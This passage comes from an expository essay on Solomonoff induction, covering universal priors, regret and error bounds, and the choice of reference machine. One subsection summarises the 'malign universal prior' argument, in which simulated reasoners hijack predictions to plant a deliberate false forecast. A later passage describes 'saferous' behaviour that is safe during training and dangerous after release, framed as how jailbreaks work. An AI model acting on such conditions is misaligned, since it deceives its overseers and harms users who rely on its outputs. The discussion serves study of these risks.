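The toy machine's coin flips first picked a hypothesis and then, for the fair coin, supplied its randomness. A universal machine does the same with every hypothesis that a program can express. Its input begins with a self-delimiting code for some machine Tᵢ, and whatever follows is input for Tᵢ. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, group the programs by this opening code, which turns the formula for M into a mixture:

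M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−length of the code for Tᵢ) × λᵢ(x)

Here λᵢ(x) is the probability that Tᵢ, given coin flips as input, prints a string beginning with x. Each machine is a hypothesis, and by Kraft's inequality, the weights sum to at most one.

Wood and colleagues also prove the converse. For any mixture over all these hypotheses with positive weights that a program can approximate from below, they construct a universal machine that, when fed coin flips, gives every non-empty string exactly the same probability as the mixture does. Coin flips and mixtures therefore define the same class of priors.

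The standard member of this class is the mixture with the weights introduced earlier:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x), summed over all hypotheses ν in the class

ξ(x) and M(x) need not be equal on a given reference machine, but *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) states that they agree up to a constant factor independent of x.

The weight 2^(−K(ν)) counts only the shortest program for ν, while the probability of producing ν by coin flips includes every program for it, so the two can differ. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* favours counting every program. A hypothesis can then be probable because it has a short description or because it has many descriptions, as physical laws might if they can be written in many coordinate systems.

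Sterkenburg doubts that either definition supports Occam's razor. One can replace the fair coin with, for example, a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten, and still obtain the same class of priors from suitable universal machines. The probability of an input then depends on which bits it contains as well as how many, so a shorter input is not always more probable. He argues that the prior predicts well because of dominance, which means that the mixture gives every string at least wᵢ times the probability that hypothesis νᵢ gives it. This is true because the other terms in the sum cannot be negative. Bounds on the prediction errors depend on dominance, which holds for any positive weights. The choice of weights still affects how much data the agent needs, as the three-hypothesis example shows.

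### Programs that fall silent

The toy machine's output begins with a 0 with probability 0.25 and with a 1 with probability about 0.313. These probabilities sum to less than 1 because the machine prints nothing on the remaining inputs, about 44% of the total.

With a universal machine, there is a leak at every fork. Some programs print x and stop, and others print x and then run forever without printing another bit. These programs count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1), so

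M(x) > M(x0) + M(x1)

An assignment of probabilities that allows such losses is a semimeasure. Wood and colleagues show that the losses occur on every universal machine. Any program whose output begins with x can be given a prefix that runs it, counts the bits it prints and stops it after n bits, where n is the length of x. The new program prints x and nothing more. The prefix needs only a fixed number of bits plus a description of n, and the shortest description of n takes K(n) bits. At least a fraction c × 2^(−K(n)) of M(x) is therefore lost, where c is a positive constant that depends on the machine.

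As a result, the predictive probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to less than one. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* compares the missing probability to the possibility that the universe ends. Sterkenburg objects that a binary sequence can encode anything, including the end of the universe. He regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity. An agent that needs ordinary probabilities can divide both probabilities by their sum, as Solomonoff proposed. Hutter notes that this preserves dominance, but a program can no longer approximate the normalized prior from below.

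In principle, a computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding 2^(−length) whenever it finds a new minimal program for x. The total approaches M(x), but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it still is.

No general procedure can identify the silent programs, so they can't be excluded, although that would be simpler. A program can easily list every machine, silent ones included, but no program can list exactly the hypotheses that never lose probability. Solomonoff did not settle such questions in his 1964 paper. He wrote in the abstract that "few rigorous results are presented" and left it uncertain whether one of the paper's four models is equivalent to the others. According to Sterkenburg, one of the four was a mixture over the computable measures, which are the priors that never lose probability and whose values a program can calculate.

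Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous in a 1970 article with Alexander Zvonkin and in his dissertation of January 1971. In the dissertation, translated into English as *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (Levin, 2010), he starts with processes that turn random input into output and may stop after finitely many bits. He proves that their output distributions are exactly the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below.

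Levin then shows that one of these distributions, R, dominates all the others, meaning that for every other distribution Q in the class there is a constant C such that C × R(x) ≥ Q(x) for every string x. He builds R from a process that reads a number i from its random input and then imitates process i. The input begins with the code for i with probability roughly 1/i², so R gives each string at least about that fraction of the probability that process i gives it. Levin adds that no computable measure dominates all computable measures, which was one of his reasons for admitting processes that stop. In his letters to Kolmogorov, which *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) includes in translation, he calls R "a priori probability".

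### Becoming certain that every bit will be 1

The universal prior gives the generalisation "every bit will be 1" a positive probability, whereas Laplace's uniform prior over the bias of a coin gives it zero. Some program of finite length L prints 1s forever, so M gives a string of n 1s a probability of at least 2⁻ᴸ, however large n is.

The generalisation then approaches certainty as the 1s accumulate. Write M(1ⁿ) for the prior probability of n 1s. It can only fall as n grows, and it never falls below 2⁻ᴸ, so it approaches some positive limit c, which is the prior probability of an endless stream of 1s. After n 1s, the probability that all the remaining bits are 1s is

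c / M(1ⁿ)

Since M(1ⁿ) approaches c, this ratio approaches 1. Under Laplace's prior, c is zero, so the ratio is zero for every n. In the three-hypothesis example, the probability of the generalisation rises from 0.111 before any data to 0.991 after ten 1s and 0.99999 after twenty.

The same argument works for alternating bits, the binary digits of π or any other endless sequence that a program can print. Levin proves that these are the only individual sequences with positive universal probability. If no program can print a sequence, the agent assigns zero probability to exactly that sequence continuing forever, however much of it the agent has observed.

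Exact claims about chance also get positive weight. Hutter's weight for a computable bias θ is 2^(−K(θ)), which favours simple values such as 1/2.

After n 1s, the agent still gives some probability to a 0, because "n 1s and then a 0" fits what it has seen and a program for that sequence needs to specify little more than n. Hutter shows that the predictive probability of a 0 is 2^(−K(n)) up to a constant factor. Levin puts it at typically around 1/n, close to the 1/(n + 2) of Laplace's rule. But the values of 2^(−K(n)) add up to at most one over all n, while Laplace's probabilities add up to infinity, so his rule gives probability zero to a sequence of 1s that never ends.

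This also makes the agent more cautious at numbers that are easy to describe. An agent that counted sunrises would think the sun more likely to fail to rise on day 2²⁰ (1,048,576) than on an ordinary day nearby. Hutter concedes that this looks odd but does not find it completely absurd. People expected major software failures on 1 January 2000, and the number of cells in an early human embryo follows the powers of two.

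## Bounding the prediction errors

The guarantees for the universal prior all follow from dominance, which for a mixture P is the inequality

P(x) ≥ wᵢ × νᵢ(x)

Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into log losses and reverses the inequality:

−log₂ P(x) ≤ −log₂ νᵢ(x) − log₂ wᵢ

The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and −log₂ νᵢ(x) is the total log loss of hypothesis νᵢ. The mixture's regret against νᵢ is therefore at most −log₂ wᵢ. This bound is 1 bit for a hypothesis with weight 1/2 and 10 bits for one with weight 1/1,024. In the universal mixture, where hypothesis ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)), the bound is K(ν) bits.

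Sterkenburg emphasises that the bound holds on every sequence, whatever the source of the data. An adversary could choose each bit after seeing the agent's forecast, and the bound would still hold. It also stays the same however long the sequence runs. In the example with three hypotheses, "all 1s" started with a normalised weight of 0.111, so the agent's total loss on a stream of 1s can never exceed 3.17 bits. The agent has lost 3.16 bits by the tenth 1, so it can lose only about 0.01 bits more on all later 1s combined.

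Any rule that gives a probability for each next bit can be a hypothesis, including a rival forecaster. Sterkenburg compares the bound with an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who thought that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but that one might prove it succeeds whenever any method does. A mixture over all computable forecasters comes close to this, because its total loss exceeds that of each forecaster by at most a constant. However, an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam implies that no program can compute such a mixture.

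### At most 1,000 bad forecasts

The bound is easiest to interpret when the source is deterministic. Suppose a program prints an endless sequence, and the mixture gives that program a weight of 2^(−1,000). The program assigns probability 1 to every opening stretch of its sequence, so by dominance the mixture's probability for the sequence so far never falls below 2^(−1,000).

That probability starts at 1 or less, and each new bit multiplies it by the probability the agent gave that bit. Whenever the agent gives the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves. It can halve only 1,000 times before it reaches 2^(−1,000), so the agent makes at most 1,000 such forecasts, even if the sequence runs for a trillion bits.

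The same reasoning limits how often forecasts can be much worse than 1/2, or only slightly unsure:

| Probability given to the true next bit | Greatest number of such forecasts |
|---|---|
| 0.001 or less | 100 |
| 0.1 or less | 301 |
| 0.5 or less | 1,000 |
| 0.9 or less | 6,578 |
| 0.99 or less | 68,967 |

The errors these limits allow all count toward the same maximum of 1,000 bits of log loss. An agent that gave the true bit a probability of 0.001 on a hundred occasions would have less than four bits left for all its other forecasts.

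Hutter also bounds the total probability that the agent places on wrong bits. This total is at most the natural logarithm of 1/w, where w is the weight of the true sequence. For a weight of 2^(−1,000), the bound is about 693. Because the total stays finite over an infinite sequence, the probability placed on the wrong bit at each step must shrink towards zero. The agent's probability for the true next bit therefore tends to 1, as learning a deterministic source requires.

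A thousand bits is only 125 bytes. If the shortest program for the data were a megabyte long, the bound would allow up to eight million forecasts of 1/2 or less.

### Solomonoff's theorem for random sources

Nobody can predict a fair coin, so for random sources it makes more sense to compare the agent's forecasts with the true probabilities than with the bits. Solomonoff did this in a theorem of 1978, which *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls his central result. If a computable source μ generates the bits, then

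Σₜ E[(M(0 | past) − μ(0 | past))²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ) + constant

Here "past" means the bits before time t, and E is the average over possible pasts, weighted by their probabilities under μ. The sum is infinite, with one term for each time t.

For a source with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the right side is about 347 plus the constant. An error of 0.1 in a forecast adds 0.01 to the sum. Ignoring the constant, the expected number of forecasts that are wrong by 0.1 or more is at most about 34,700, and the expected number that are wrong by 0.5 or more is at most about 1,390.

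The proof turns the regret bound into a bound on squared errors:

1. By dominance, M(x) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every string x. The natural logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is therefore at most K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant.
2. Averaging this logarithm over the strings of n bits that μ produces gives M's expected regret against μ, in units of natural logarithms. The same limit applies for every n.
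3. Both probabilities are products of one-bit forecasts, so the expected regret is a sum with one term for each bit.
4. Each term is at least twice the squared difference between the two forecasts. If the true probability of a 1 is 0.9 and the agent forecasts 0.5, for example, the expected regret is 0.37 and twice the squared difference is 0.32.
5. Twice the expected sum of squared differences is therefore at most K(μ) × ln 2 plus a constant. Halving both sides gives the theorem.

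Because the infinite sum is finite, the differences tend to zero with μ-probability 1. The universal prior therefore learns every computable source, in Sterkenburg's sense.

Even when the average error is bounded, there could be a small chance of an enormous error. Hutter and Muchnik (2007) show in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* that this chance is tiny. They measure error by the Hellinger distance, which sums the squared differences between the square roots of the two forecasts' probabilities. For a source with weight 2^(−1,000), the expected total is at most 693. The probability that the total exceeds 693 by c or more is at most e^(−c/2), so it reaches 713 less than once in 22,000 runs.

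Accurate forecasts also lead to good decisions, at least when the decisions do not affect the data. Hutter considers an agent that makes a choice before each observation and then suffers a loss between 0 and 1. He compares its expected total loss with that of someone who knows the true probabilities. The square roots of the two totals differ by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is about 37 for a weight w of 2^(−1,000). If the informed person loses 10,000, the agent loses at most about 18,800. If the informed person loses a million, the agent loses at most about 1.08 million, so the relative disadvantage shrinks as the losses grow.

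### What a computable source is

Solomonoff's theorem assumes that a program can calculate μ(x) for any string x, to within any margin of error. Within that limit, the bits can depend on one another in complicated ways, and the source can change its behaviour over time.

The assumption excludes a coin whose bias no program can compute, and a sequence that records which programs eventually halt. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who calls the universal prior reliable everywhere must believe that nature never produces such sources, a belief he finds hard to evaluate. The statistician M. J. Schervish remarked that statisticians are limited to what they can compute, but nature may not be.

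The regret bound does not depend on the source. Laplace's rule of succession is a computable forecaster whose predictions converge to the bias of any coin. Even if that bias is uncomputable, the universal prior loses at most a constant number of bits more than Laplace's rule.

An uncomputable source can still make the agent fail completely by always printing the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. The agent then gives the true bit a probability of at most 1/2 every time, so it loses at least n bits on the first n observations. But no computable forecaster can do much better on this sequence, because if one lost far fewer than n bits, M's regret against it would exceed the bound.

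### When the errors occur

All these bounds limit the agent's total loss, but not when it occurs. For example, if the source prints ten 1s and then 0s forever, the three-hypothesis agent loses 13.17 bits in total: 3.16 on the ten 1s, 7.69 on the first 0 and 2.32 on all later 0s. More than half the loss falls on the first 0, which arrives just when the agent has become confident that the 1s will continue.

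Under the universal prior, such a surprise can come extremely late. A program that prints 1s up to bit number 10¹⁰⁰ and 0s afterwards can be short, because 10¹⁰⁰ is easy to describe. The program's length limits the agent's loss when the change comes, but not how long the change takes to come. The agent also cannot count down its remaining errors, because it does not know the length of the shortest program for its source.

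A thousand errors in a trillion forecasts may be harmless, but one error could be disastrous if someone relied on that forecast for a major decision.

### Programs that contain reasoners

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that errors might be deliberately placed in important forecasts. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* dates his argument to a 2016 blog post. He asked what happens if people apply the universal prior to a stream of bits from a camera and base economically significant decisions on the predictions.

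The obvious program for generating the camera's data simulates the physics of our universe, finds the camera within it and converts what the camera records into bits. Even if the laws of physics can be written in a few bits, picking out one camera among everything in the universe takes many more.

Christiano compares this with a program that simulates a different universe with very simple laws. He expects that a Turing machine with two to four states could run a universe rich enough for life. Given enough time, intelligent beings might evolve there and spread. The program also needs a rule for reading bits out of that universe, such as recording one cell of a grid at regular intervals.

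The inhabitants might work out that their universe has a short program and therefore has some weight in the universal prior. If they wanted to influence other universes, they could look for the places where a simple rule would read bits, and control what happens there. They could then simulate civilisations that use the universal prior and reproduce the data that one of those civilisations is trying to predict. Their program would gain weight with every correct bit. Whenever they chose, they could output a false continuation to change a decision.

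Suppose the correct program for the camera has 1,000 bits and the inhabitants' program has 970. The inhabitants' program then starts with 2³⁰ (about a billion) times the weight, and that ratio stays the same as long as both programs predict every bit correctly. When they first disagree, the agent favors the inhabitants' program by about a billion to one. Its prediction is false, and the error eliminates the program and adds about 30 bits to the agent's log loss. This is well within the 1,000 bits that the regret bound allows.

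Christiano thought such programs probably made up the largest part of the universal prior when people use it for meaningful decisions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops the argument with examples. Christiano later called his post unclear. In a comment on *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he began to retell it as a story about what people would see if they came to believe they lived in the imagination of someone thinking about the universal prior.

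One objection is that the inhabitants of the simulated universe cannot see the program's output. Nothing inside their universe shows which events the program records, or whether it records them as 0s or 1s. For every machine that writes a 1 in a given situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. Inhabitants who wanted to keep their influence would do best to leave their universe undisturbed, and a deliberate false prediction would end that influence. Christiano thinks they need no signal from outside, because they could list the simplest ways of reading bits from their universe and send messages through many of them at once.

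Another objection is that the inhabitants have to understand the universal prior well enough to exploit it, using less computation than its user needs to run it. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* questions whether they can. A reply in that post's discussion grants that the inhabitants need a more efficient method than the user's, but points out that algorithms for the same problem nearly always differ greatly in efficiency.

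The inhabitants must also identify the string they want to imitate. A program that picks out "data on which someone bases an important decision using the universal prior" might need as many bits as one that locates the camera, in which case the 30-bit advantage would disappear. Nobody knows these lengths, and they depend on the reference machine. Christiano's argument therefore does not establish that the universal prior would mislead its users, but the error bounds cannot rule this out, because they would hold even if he were right.

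### Random sequences on which the forecasts fail

Solomonoff's theorem guarantees that the forecasts converge with probability 1, but it does not settle whether they converge on every sequence that looks typical of its source. The standard definition of "typical" is Per Martin-Löf's. A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a source if it passes every test of randomness that a program can carry out, such as checking that a fair coin's proportion of 1s approaches one half.

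Levin found an equivalent definition that uses the universal prior M. A sequence is random for μ if there is a constant c such that M assigns every initial segment of the sequence at most c times the probability that μ assigns it. The sequence that always continues with M's less probable bit is random for a fair coin, because M assigns its first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and a fair coin assigns them exactly 2⁻ⁿ.

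Hutter and Muchnik use a similar sequence to show that convergence can fail. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) gives a version of the construction for a fair coin. It adds a 0 if the resulting n-bit string has a universal probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ, and a 1 otherwise. Adding a 1 in that case stays within the limit, because the probabilities of the two extensions never add up to more than that of the string before them. The sequence is therefore random, even though a fixed rule determines every bit.

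Hutter and Muchnik then average any universal prior with a specially designed semimeasure, which gives another universal prior. They prove that on a non-vanishing fraction of the bits, the forecast from at least one of the two priors is off by more than a fixed margin. So the forecasts of at least one universal prior never converge to the correct value of 1/2.

This is compatible with the regret bound because the errors go in both directions. The faulty prior assigns the true bit a probability sometimes above 1/2 and sometimes below, so its gains and losses in log loss roughly cancel. Its regret against the fair coin therefore stays bounded even though its forecasts keep changing.

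Hutter and Muchnik left open whether some other universal prior might converge on every random sequence. Saarinen reports that Lattimore and Hutter answered this in 2015 by showing that every universal mixture fails on some sequence that is random for a fair coin. Saarinen's University of Amsterdam thesis extends Hutter and Muchnik's result to every computable source whose probabilities stay a fixed distance away from 0 and 1, such as a coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten.

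The probability that a fair coin produces a sequence on which a given universal prior fails is zero. The failures also depend on including semimeasures in the mixture. Hutter and Muchnik show that a mixture over only the computable measures, which never lose probability, converges on every random sequence. But their bound on its total error is far weaker than Solomonoff's, because it grows double-exponentially with the source's complexity rather than in proportion to it.

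### Whether short programs are what matters

The proofs above require only that the true source have a positive weight, not that shorter programs have larger weights. This supports Sterkenburg's view that the universal prior is reliable because of dominance rather than simplicity. He made a similar point in a 2016 article on Solomonoff prediction and Occam's razor.

Biased coins and mixtures with any computable positive weights yield the same class of priors as fair coin flips, so one can define the class without mentioning short programs.

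Sterkenburg also doubts that favouring simplicity distinguishes one predictor from another. Every predictor corresponds to a code that gives probable strings short descriptions, since a string with probability 2⁻ᴸ can have a codeword of about L bits. Every predictor therefore favours strings that are simple in its own code.

The weights still determine how soon the agent learns each pattern. If "all 1s" and "ten 1s, then 0s" swapped weights in the three-hypothesis example, the agent could still learn either pattern, but its greatest possible loss on endless 1s would rise from 3.17 to 13.17 bits.

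Dominance would be useless in practice if the weights were extremely small. An agent that gave "all 1s" a weight of 2^(−1,000,000,000) would eventually learn to predict 1s, but the bound would allow a billion bad forecasts first. If an agent will see only a million bits, the guarantee doesn't help it for a hypothesis with a weight below 2^(−1,000,000), because assigning probability 1/2 to every bit would give it a total log loss of only a million bits.

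No choice of weights can make every pattern quick to learn. The weights add up to at most one, so at most 1,024 hypotheses can have a regret bound of ten bits or less, and the choice of prior determines which ones.

Hutter argues for the weights 2^(−K) on the grounds that they dominate all other priors over the hypotheses. Suppose a 200-bit program can compute a different list of weights. A hypothesis can then be specified by giving that program followed by the hypothesis's codeword under those weights, so the hypothesis's complexity K is at most about 200 bits more than the length of the codeword. Switching to the other weights would therefore lower the regret bound for any hypothesis by at most about 200 bits.

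This is a good reason to use the universal weights when we have no idea which patterns to expect. It also supports Sterkenburg to some extent, since it again relies on dominance, this time among lists of weights. A handicap of 200 bits is large for an agent with only a few hundred observations. Such an agent will learn soon enough only if the source it faces has a short program on the reference machine its designer happened to choose.

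## Choosing the language in which programs are measured

Two people who build universal priors on different reference machines will disagree about which programs are short, but only up to a fixed limit. Call their machines U and V. Since U is universal, some code of c bits makes it imitate V. Putting that code in front of any program for V gives a program for U with the same output, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

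where K_U and K_V are the complexities measured on the two machines. Another translator makes V imitate U, which gives the reverse inequality. If c is the length of the longer translator, the two complexities never differ by more than c bits, whatever the string. This is the invariance theorem. Sterkenburg credits Solomonoff with an early indication of it.

The same limit applies to the priors. Random input to U begins with the translator with probability 2^(−c), and U then behaves like V, so M_U(x) is at least 2^(−c) × M_V(x). On any sequence, the total log loss of the prior on U therefore exceeds that of the prior on V by at most c bits. Using U instead of V raises the bound on the number of forecasts that give the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less by at most c for a deterministic source, and raises Solomonoff's bound on the sum of squared errors by at most about 0.35c for a random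 source. With a translator of 1,000 bits and a million observations, the extra log loss averages at most a thousandth of a bit per observation.

Hutter uses similar reasoning to show that the universal prior, unlike the uniform one, is almost the same whether one works with a coin's bias or its square root. A program that computes the bias needs only a few more instructions to compute its square root, so the weight 2^(−K) changes by at most a constant factor. The same is true of merging or splitting categories by a simple rule.

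### Data shorter than the translator

The theorem guarantees little when the data are short. If x has fewer than c bits, a fair coin gives x a probability greater than 2^(−c). The inequality therefore allows U's prior to give x a lower probability than a fair coin would, even when V's prior gives x a probability close to 1.

One can easily build a universal machine whose prior makes almost any forecast one likes. For example, any universal machine U can be turned into another universal machine, V, that works as follows. If the first ten bits of its input are all 0, V passes the rest to U. Otherwise, V prints ten 1s and a 0, then stops. On random input, V prints that string with probability at least 1,023/1,024, so after ten 1s its prior gives another 1 a probability below 1/1,000.

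V is still universal, because when it is given ten 0s followed by any program for U, it does what U would do with that program. All the theorems about universal priors therefore apply to V, and its total log loss is at most ten bits more than U's. If the eleventh bit is 1, that observation rules out the rigged inputs, and V's later forecasts are identical to U's. The rigging therefore causes one confident mistake. A prefix of a thousand 0s would allow about a hundred such mistakes.

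Ebtekar and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showing that, for any chosen length, a universal prior can distribute its probability arbitrarily over the strings of that length.

Sterkenburg explains that the theorem's force depends on what one fixes first. If one fixes two machines and then studies longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks to zero. If one fixes the sequence and then chooses the machines, the difference can be as large as one likes. He adds that for any two universal priors, there are sequences on which their forecasts never converge. (On data from a computable source, they do converge with probability 1.)

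Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical translator. He expects translators between natural machines to be a reasonable size, perhaps 100 bits or maybe even 2³⁰, but not 2⁵⁰⁰. A translator of 2³⁰ bits would take up about 134 megabytes, so his range includes translators long enough to matter for most data sets.

### Exchanging two weights

The three-hypothesis agent gave "all 1s" a weight of 1/16 and "ten 1s, then 0s" a weight of 2⁻¹⁴. A second agent, whose language has a 14-bit code for "all 1s" and a 4-bit code for "ten 1s, then 0s", swaps these two weights. Both agents give the fair coin a weight of 1/2.

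In units of 1/16,384, the second agent starts with a weight of 8,192 on the fair coin, 1 on "all 1s" and 1,024 on "ten 1s, then 0s". Ten 1s reduce the coin's weight to 8, as before, so the agent gives another 1 a probability of (4 + 1) / 1,033, or about 0.005.

| 1s seen so far | Forecast of a 1, original language | Forecast of a 1, exchanged language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | 0.556 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
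| 9 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 11 | 0.998 | 0.600 |
| 15 | 0.9999 | 0.900 |
| 20 | 0.999996 | 0.996 |

The agents make identical forecasts for the first ten bits, so an observer couldn't tell from their record which one to trust on the eleventh. If that bit is a 1, the second agent loses 7.7 bits on it and then recovers quickly. That forecast accounts for most of the ten bits that the exchange adds to its total loss on an endless stream of 1s.

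We cannot tell which of the two languages is contrived from the length of the translator between them. The second language is the first with a filter that flips every output bit after the tenth. The filter turns "all 1s" into "ten 1s, then 0s" and vice versa, and it leaves a fair coin fair. Applying the filter twice undoes it, so the same instruction translates in both directions.

Nelson Goodman used colours to raise this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, and called it the new riddle of induction. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Before that date, every emerald examined is both green and grue. For an emerald first examined after the date, "all emeralds are green" predicts green and "all emeralds are grue" predicts blue.

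The definition of "grue" mentions a date, which makes the word seem artificial, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps green and blue, would need a date to define "green". Goodman answered that people should prefer words with a long record of use in predictions. This relies on past experience, so it is open to the same no-free-lunch objection as learning a prior from earlier problems.

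Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety. Suppose developers train a system to give safe responses, and some condition holds throughout training but not after release. A response is "saferous" if it is safe and given while the condition holds, or dangerous and given when it does not. The training data fit "saferous" as well as they fit "safe". Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most techniques for getting a language model to ignore its safety training work by introducing such a condition.

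Every predictor favours strings that have short descriptions in its own code, so description length alone does not determine which strings are simple. In the code that corresponds to Laplace's rule, ten 1s take 4 bits and 0101010101 takes 12, so the alternating string counts as more complicated. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that "simplicity" can describe any preference unless one also says why a particular language should measure it.

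### Natural machines and averages over machines

The most direct proposal is to choose a small or natural machine. This excludes crude rigging, because a machine built to print a particular long string must contain that string in its rules. But a machine's size depends on the notation for its rules, including how many tapes and symbols it has and what counts as a single step, so choosing a notation raises much the same problem as choosing a machine.

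A weaker version of the proposal is easier to defend. If short translators connect all the languages that people consider natural, the choice among them matters little for long sequences of data. But the filter in the example is also short, so two languages that both run on small machines might still differ by ten bits in their predictions of the eleventh bit.

Sterkenburg leaves open whether someone could make a good case that one machine is the most natural, but he points out that the case would have to come from outside the theory. The proofs that universal priors are reliable apply equally to all of them, so they provide no reason to choose one.

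In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Markus Müller looked for a reason to favor some machines over others, starting from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. He considered feeding random bits to a universal machine until it imitates another machine, then feeding random bits to that one, and so on. If this process converged, the long-run share of time spent on each machine would be a probability for that machine, independent of the starting point. Averaging over machines, weighted by these probabilities, would then give a single prior.

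Hutter called this an interesting attempt, but Müller himself proved that it fails because no such long-run distribution exists over the set of all machines. If the strings that every machine prints are renamed in the same way, the renamed machines imitate one another exactly as easily as the originals did. A unique long-run distribution would therefore have to give a machine and its renamed version the same probability. But there are infinitely many ways to rename the outputs, and infinitely many machines cannot share the same positive probability. Müller found that the method can work for some restricted sets of machines, but then someone has to choose the set.

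### Giving the agent what people already know

Agents usually start with more than a few bits of data. Their background knowledge y could be as large as all of science. Hutter proposes two ways to supply it, one of which is to put y on an extra input tape that every program can read. Each hypothesis ν then has weight 2^(−K(ν|y)), where K(ν|y) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν with the help of y. Since programs can ignore the tape, extra knowledge never raises the error bound by more than a constant.

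Alternatively, one can place y before the new data x and have the agent predict the whole string yx. The combined string is long, and the agent will have made most of its machine-dependent mistakes on y before it reaches x. Hutter illustrates learning from earlier data with a stream of identical pictures, each with a complexity of a million bits. The ordinary bound allows about a million errors. But the number of errors after the first picture depends on how many bits it takes to specify the source given that picture, and an instruction to repeat the picture takes very few.

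The two methods can produce different forecasts. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a long history of 0s. If an agent has predicted that history bit by bit, the probability it gives to a 1 coming next tends to zero as the history grows, but if it starts afresh with the history on an extra tape, that probability never falls below some fixed positive value. This is because a short program that prints 1 without reading the tape keeps its weight.

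An agent that starts afresh in each new task has a separate regret bound for each one, while an agent that continues has a single bound over all tasks. If the bound for one rival were 50 bits, regret over a hundred tasks could reach 5,000 bits for an agent that started afresh each time, compared with 50 for one that continued.

Background knowledge also makes rigging harder. A designer who wanted a machine to make the agent switch its forecast immediately after y would need to know where y ends. A machine chosen before y was collected is unlikely to cause a switch at exactly that point. Hutter suggests treating a person's subjective prior as an objective universal prior updated on all of that person's experience. Two people who share much of their experience would then agree on most things, even if they had started with different machines.

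### Measuring programs from where the learner stands

Ebtekar and colleagues use background knowledge as the standard for choosing a language. They follow the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, who argued that people can only use methods accessible to them. A predictor that contains next year's sports results would be excellent, but nobody can write it now, so a learner need not regret doing worse than it.

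One can measure how inaccessible a piece of information is by the length of the shortest instruction that retrieves it. To specify the text of *Hamlet*, one could write out the whole play, send a compressed file, give a short download command to a computer with internet access, or say "text of *Hamlet*" to someone who knows it by heart. Each instruction is shorter than the one before but requires the recipient to already have access to more. A learner's information vantage point is everything it can already access.

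More data does not always help. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a library that contains every possible 410-page book. Directions to one of its books would generally be as long as the book, so owning the library would not make any particular text easier to obtain.

This is one explanation of why f(x) = x is a better guess than the cubic g that fits the same three examples. A learner can easily write a program that selects f after seeing only the first example. To select g, it needs information equivalent to all three. The preference for f therefore depends on what the learner could have written before seeing the data, and does not require a general ranking of functions by simplicity.

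The reference machine U gets an extra tape containing q, the learner's background information. M^q(x) is the universal probability of x when programs can read q. If q contains a Python interpreter, a program can run Python code by giving the interpreter's address instead of including the whole interpreter. The choice of U then matters less, because the tape already contains any better language the learner knows.

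### Regret against a better-informed rival

The main result of Ebtekar and colleagues, their Theorem 3, compares M^q with a rival predictor that has the code p. They define the information that p holds about the data x, beyond what q already provides, as

I(p : x | q) = log₂ [M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)]

where M^(p,q) is the universal prior with access to both p and q. For example, if the data have probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ under M^q and 2⁻⁴⁰⁰ once p is on the tape too, then p holds 600 bits of information about them. The theorem states that on every finite sequence x,

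regret of M^q against the rival ≤ I(p : x | q) + constant

The constant depends only on U. The proof has three steps:

1. A universal prior that can read p can run the rival, so M^p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives x. The regret is therefore at most log₂ [M^p(x) / M^q(x)] plus a constant.
2. Dividing both probabilities by M^(p,q)(x) splits this logarithm into two parts. It equals the information that p adds to q, minus the information that q adds to p.
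3. Access to an extra tape never costs more than a constant, so the subtracted part cannot be far below zero. Dropping it gives the theorem.

Keeping the subtracted part gives a tighter bound. For example, if the rival's code adds 600 bits but lacks 800 bits that the learner has, M^q beats the rival by at least 200 bits, up to a constant.

The usual bound depends on the length of the rival's code, which may have little to do with the data. A rival might contain an endless supply of random bits for its own use. Its code would then be infinitely long and the usual bound useless. But random bits unrelated to the data contain almost no information about it, so Theorem 3 still gives a small regret.

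Another theorem in the paper limits how much information the learner's competitors can add when they produce a rival. If a program of r bits generates the rival's code from q and coin flips, the expected information that this code adds is at most r bits plus a constant. The chance of exceeding that limit by 20 bits through luck is therefore less than one in a million. A designer can give a predictor everything she knows, but she cannot write a short program that reliably produces facts about data she has not seen.

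These results assume that human designers are processes a computer could in principle simulate, and that M^q has unlimited computing time. Unlimited computing time makes a great deal accessible. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. A learner with limited time could lose badly to a rival that has no extra information but uses a faster method.

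The theorem also holds only for log loss. Suppose the learner must name the next bit outright and loses a point for each mistake. An adversary can make it wrong every time by choosing the other bit. Over a million bits, one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" makes at least 500,000 fewer mistakes than the learner, although neither rule contains any real information about the data.

### Whether the choice is still an assumption

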